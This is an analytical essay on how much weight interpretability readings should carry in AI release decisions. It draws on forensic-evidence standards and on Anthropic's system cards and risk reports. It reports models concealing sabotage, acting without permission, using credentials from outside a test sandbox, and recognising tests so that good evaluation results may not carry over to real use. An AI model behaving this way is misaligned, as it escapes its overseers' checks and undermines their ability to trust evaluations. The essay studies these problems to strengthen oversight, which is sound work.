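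If the starting probability is 1 percent, the developer needs a ratio of almost 1,900 and a false positive rate of about 0.04 percent. To demonstrate that rate, the developer would have to test roughly 7,000 innocent cases without an error. Few teams will run a test that large, so a surprising claim needs support from evidence other than the reading.

The requirements below are a proposal based on these calculations and on the forensic and interpretability studies. Release decisions have two columns because a reading that delays a release needs much less support than one that helps justify it.

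| | Suggest a hypothesis | Support a published conclusion | Delay a release | Help justify a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | None | Measured false positive rate, including on lookalikes | Rough false positive rate | Measured false negative rate on realistic hidden behaviors |
| Blinding | None | First reading without context | Only if it costs no time | First reading without context |
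| Controls | None | Innocent lookalikes, read in the same way | A few innocent lookalikes | Planted cases that the reader should find |
| Replication | None | A second reader, and another team for important claims | During the delay | Outside evaluators, before release |
| Corroboration | The next step | A check that does not share the tool's errors | During the delay | Enough other evidence to justify release without the reading |

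Under the rule in the bottom right cell, a clean reading could add confidence but never decide a release by itself. This rule is right while tools miss most well-hidden secrets. Relaxing the rule would be reasonable if a tool reliably found 95 percent of the secrets that researchers had implanted by the most realistic methods.

The planted cases should resemble the inputs the model will receive after release. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which an SAE feature for refusing requests, identified in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. Anyone who tested that feature only on chats would have overestimated how much it could detect elsewhere.

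### How Anthropic has used readings

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic called its interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". It found that the model was better than its predecessor at concealing sabotage and more inclined to act without permission when operating a computer, but said that neither problem was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment. Anthropic chose the safety standard for the release based on the model's dangerous abilities, so that choice would stand without the interpretability readings.

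Human judgement whose accuracy had not been measured did affect the decision in another way. Anthropic's benchmarks could no longer easily rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next level of concern for AI research, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its own employees. Readings could come to influence safety decisions in the same way if behavioral tests stop giving clear answers and nothing better is available.

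The most important reading in that card cast doubt on other evidence. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's caveat that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly. Used this way, a reading makes a developer less confident that good test results will carry over to real use. If researchers mistook ordinary text for suspicion, the developer would be too cautious, which is less harmful than overconfidence.

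The same evidence can also be reassuring. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". Because the claim is that the effects are small, its value depends on how large an effect the experiments could have missed.

The models' actions have changed Anthropic's risk rating more clearly than readings have. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" when it released Mythos 5.1 in September, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The card for Opus 5.5 later that month kept the new rating.

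Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument behind these ratings in eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. Four arguments support it:

- experience with earlier models suggests it is unlikely
- experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests it is somewhat unlikely
- the processes used to train these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it
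- the alignment assessment makes it unlikely

Readings are part of the alignment assessment, so they contribute to only one of the four arguments. The rating might therefore seem to hold even if every reading were wrong. When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, Anthropic accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened the argument from the alignment assessment. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the other arguments sufficient.

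But the four arguments are not independent. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could pass its alignment assessment. Its predecessors could have passed theirs the same way, which would also undermine the argument from experience. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, measurements of evaluation awareness matter more to the overall rating than their place in the argument suggests.

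thezvi raises a different worry about how Anthropic updates the argument. Each new card describes only what has changed since the last one, and the company may dismiss a series of small changes that would look serious together. One remedy would be to restate the whole case from time to time as if for the first time.

### The November reading of Mythos 5.2

On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model, with looser safeguards in Mythos for approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, the enclosure meant to contain a model during a test, in 3.1 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. It also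 reports that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it suspected a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the tools' output from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the output connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

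In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, where these figures appear, cheema (2026) argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. The omission matters because the right response depends on that effect. The sandbox results are too optimistic if suspicion makes the model behave better, but they may be accurate if it only makes the model mention the test and carry on as before.

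The scoring system makes this harder to judge. A transcript in which the model noticed a test but did nothing about it would score between 2 and 5, so the model may have noticed tests in many more than 43 percent of transcripts. To give a higher score, the judge had to decide from the tool's output that the awareness influenced a choice. In the CHIVE experiments, similar tools did not help AI predictors tell real causes of behavior from false ones, so the judge's verdicts about causes need independent support.

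Two further experiments would make the 43 percent figure much more useful. Anthropic could apply the same scoring to transcripts from ordinary use, where high scores should be rare, and report the two results together. It could also suppress the model's representations of being tested, as it did with Opus 4.6, then repeat the sandbox scenarios to see whether the 3.1 percent rises.

### Choosing the words

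In 2008, a firearms examiner proposed to tell a New York court that shell casings from a crime scene matched the defendant's gun "to a reasonable scientific certainty". *Up to the Courts* (Skene, 2018) recounts that when Judge Jed Rakoff asked for the method's error rate, the examiner said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. The phrase "scientific certainty" suggested a measurement that he had never made.

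Some judges responded by limiting fingerprint and firearms examiners to describing similarities between two samples. The examiners could not tell the jury how likely it was that such similar samples came from different sources. Critics object that this still misleads jurors, who tend to give experts too much weight when they hear nothing about possible errors. Modest wording helps only if the expert also says how often the finding would occur by mistake.

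Words such as "believed" and "aware" cause the same problem in interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe unverbalized evaluation awareness as cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Their experiments showed that descriptions mention tests more often when prompts look like tests, which is a weaker claim. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote of the model's destructive actions that its analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". A reader will imagine a person who knows they are doing wrong, but the activations might only encode that people usually forbid that kind of action.

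Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card does better, saying that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". This describes information in the activations without making a claim about how the model uses it, though a figure would be more useful than "largely".

A developer could choose its wording according to the evidence it has:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
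|---|---|
| "The tool's descriptions mentioned a test in 12 of 50 transcripts" | The tool's output and the rule for sampling it |
| "The activations carried information about tests" | Controls without a test, and preferably a second tool |
| "Information about tests changed what the model did" | An experiment that alters the prompt or the activations and measures the effect |
| "The model believed it was in a test" | All of this, and evidence that the information guides its behavior in many situations, as a belief would |

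Researchers who find sentences like the first too clumsy for a summary can still include a comparison in a short sentence, such as "signs of test awareness appeared in 43 percent of audit transcripts and 4 percent of ordinary ones". (The 4 percent figure is invented.) From this, a reader who knows nothing about activations can see that the method distinguishes between the two kinds of transcript and that it sometimes finds awareness where there should be none.

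### Who checks

Anthropic makes the final decision about its own models. For Opus 4.6, several internal teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, and a separate internal team reviewed and criticised the report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then chose the safety standard. The process that Anthropic describes does not require a reading to have a measured error rate at any stage.

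Outsiders have also had a role since at least October 2025, when Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and a review by METR. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the danger from the company's misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. More recently, METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Both evaluators and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2.

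An outside measurement can expose a disagreement even when the developer makes the final decision. METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model was doubling its pace of progress, which was the threshold in its policy. thezvi argues that METR's estimate rules out confidence in that claim, although the estimate concerned a newer internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a document for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

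An outside estimate of the false positive and false negative rates for readings would be useful in the same way, because anyone could compare it with the developer's conclusions. Outside evaluators need access to the model's internals to produce one. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues for this access because a deceptive model could appear harmless when it recognises that it is being tested. It wants evaluators to be able to alter a model's activations during tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

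Access alone would not make outsiders' readings accurate, because outsiders would be using much the same tools. Their error rates would need testing too. Auditors also need criteria for deciding whether a reading is good enough. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim about a model's internals should count as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. These requirements are sensible, but an auditor would need more detail to apply them. For example, a reading that correctly predicts a model's behavior half the time is somewhat predictive, and the auditor would have to know whether that is enough.

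### Whether these standards are too strict

Strict standards could lead developers to throw away useful warnings. Skene makes a similar point about courts, which can admit evidence with limits instead of either excluding it or accepting it in full. Scientists establish a method's validity gradually, over many studies, so there is no single point at which it becomes reliable. This is a good reason not to ban untested readings, but it does little to justify citing them as established facts in the meantime. Under the proposed requirements, an untested reading can still start an investigation, and a reading with only a rough error rate can delay a release.

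Experience can be trusted only when people find out about their mistakes, which Skene explains by comparing forensic examiners with car mechanics. A mechanic who wrongly blames the fuel pump finds out when she replaces it and the car still won't start, but an examiner who wrongly matches two fingerprints may never find out. Interpretability researchers who use readings to fix models get the same kind of feedback as the mechanic, provided they check whether the fix worked. Researchers who only describe what a model was thinking may never learn that they were wrong, so their experience with a tool is not enough to justify trusting their readings.

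Developers can also say that readings only suggest hypotheses, which other methods then test. This is often true of Anthropic's work. But a statement in a system card's summary that a model "is aware" of its wrongdoing is worded as a conclusion. A developer that wants the lower standard for hypotheses should call the statement a hypothesis and say what would test it.

A team can do much of its validation work between releases by building its known-answer cases and training its readers in advance, then run a smaller set of checks on each new model. This responds to the most practical objection, that release decisions cannot wait for studies. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, and nobody could run a large validation study from scratch for each.

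If there is no time even for those, the developer should give the untested reading less weight when it decides. A court usually has to reach a final verdict, while a developer can release a model to a few partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and finish testing its readings before giving everyone else access.
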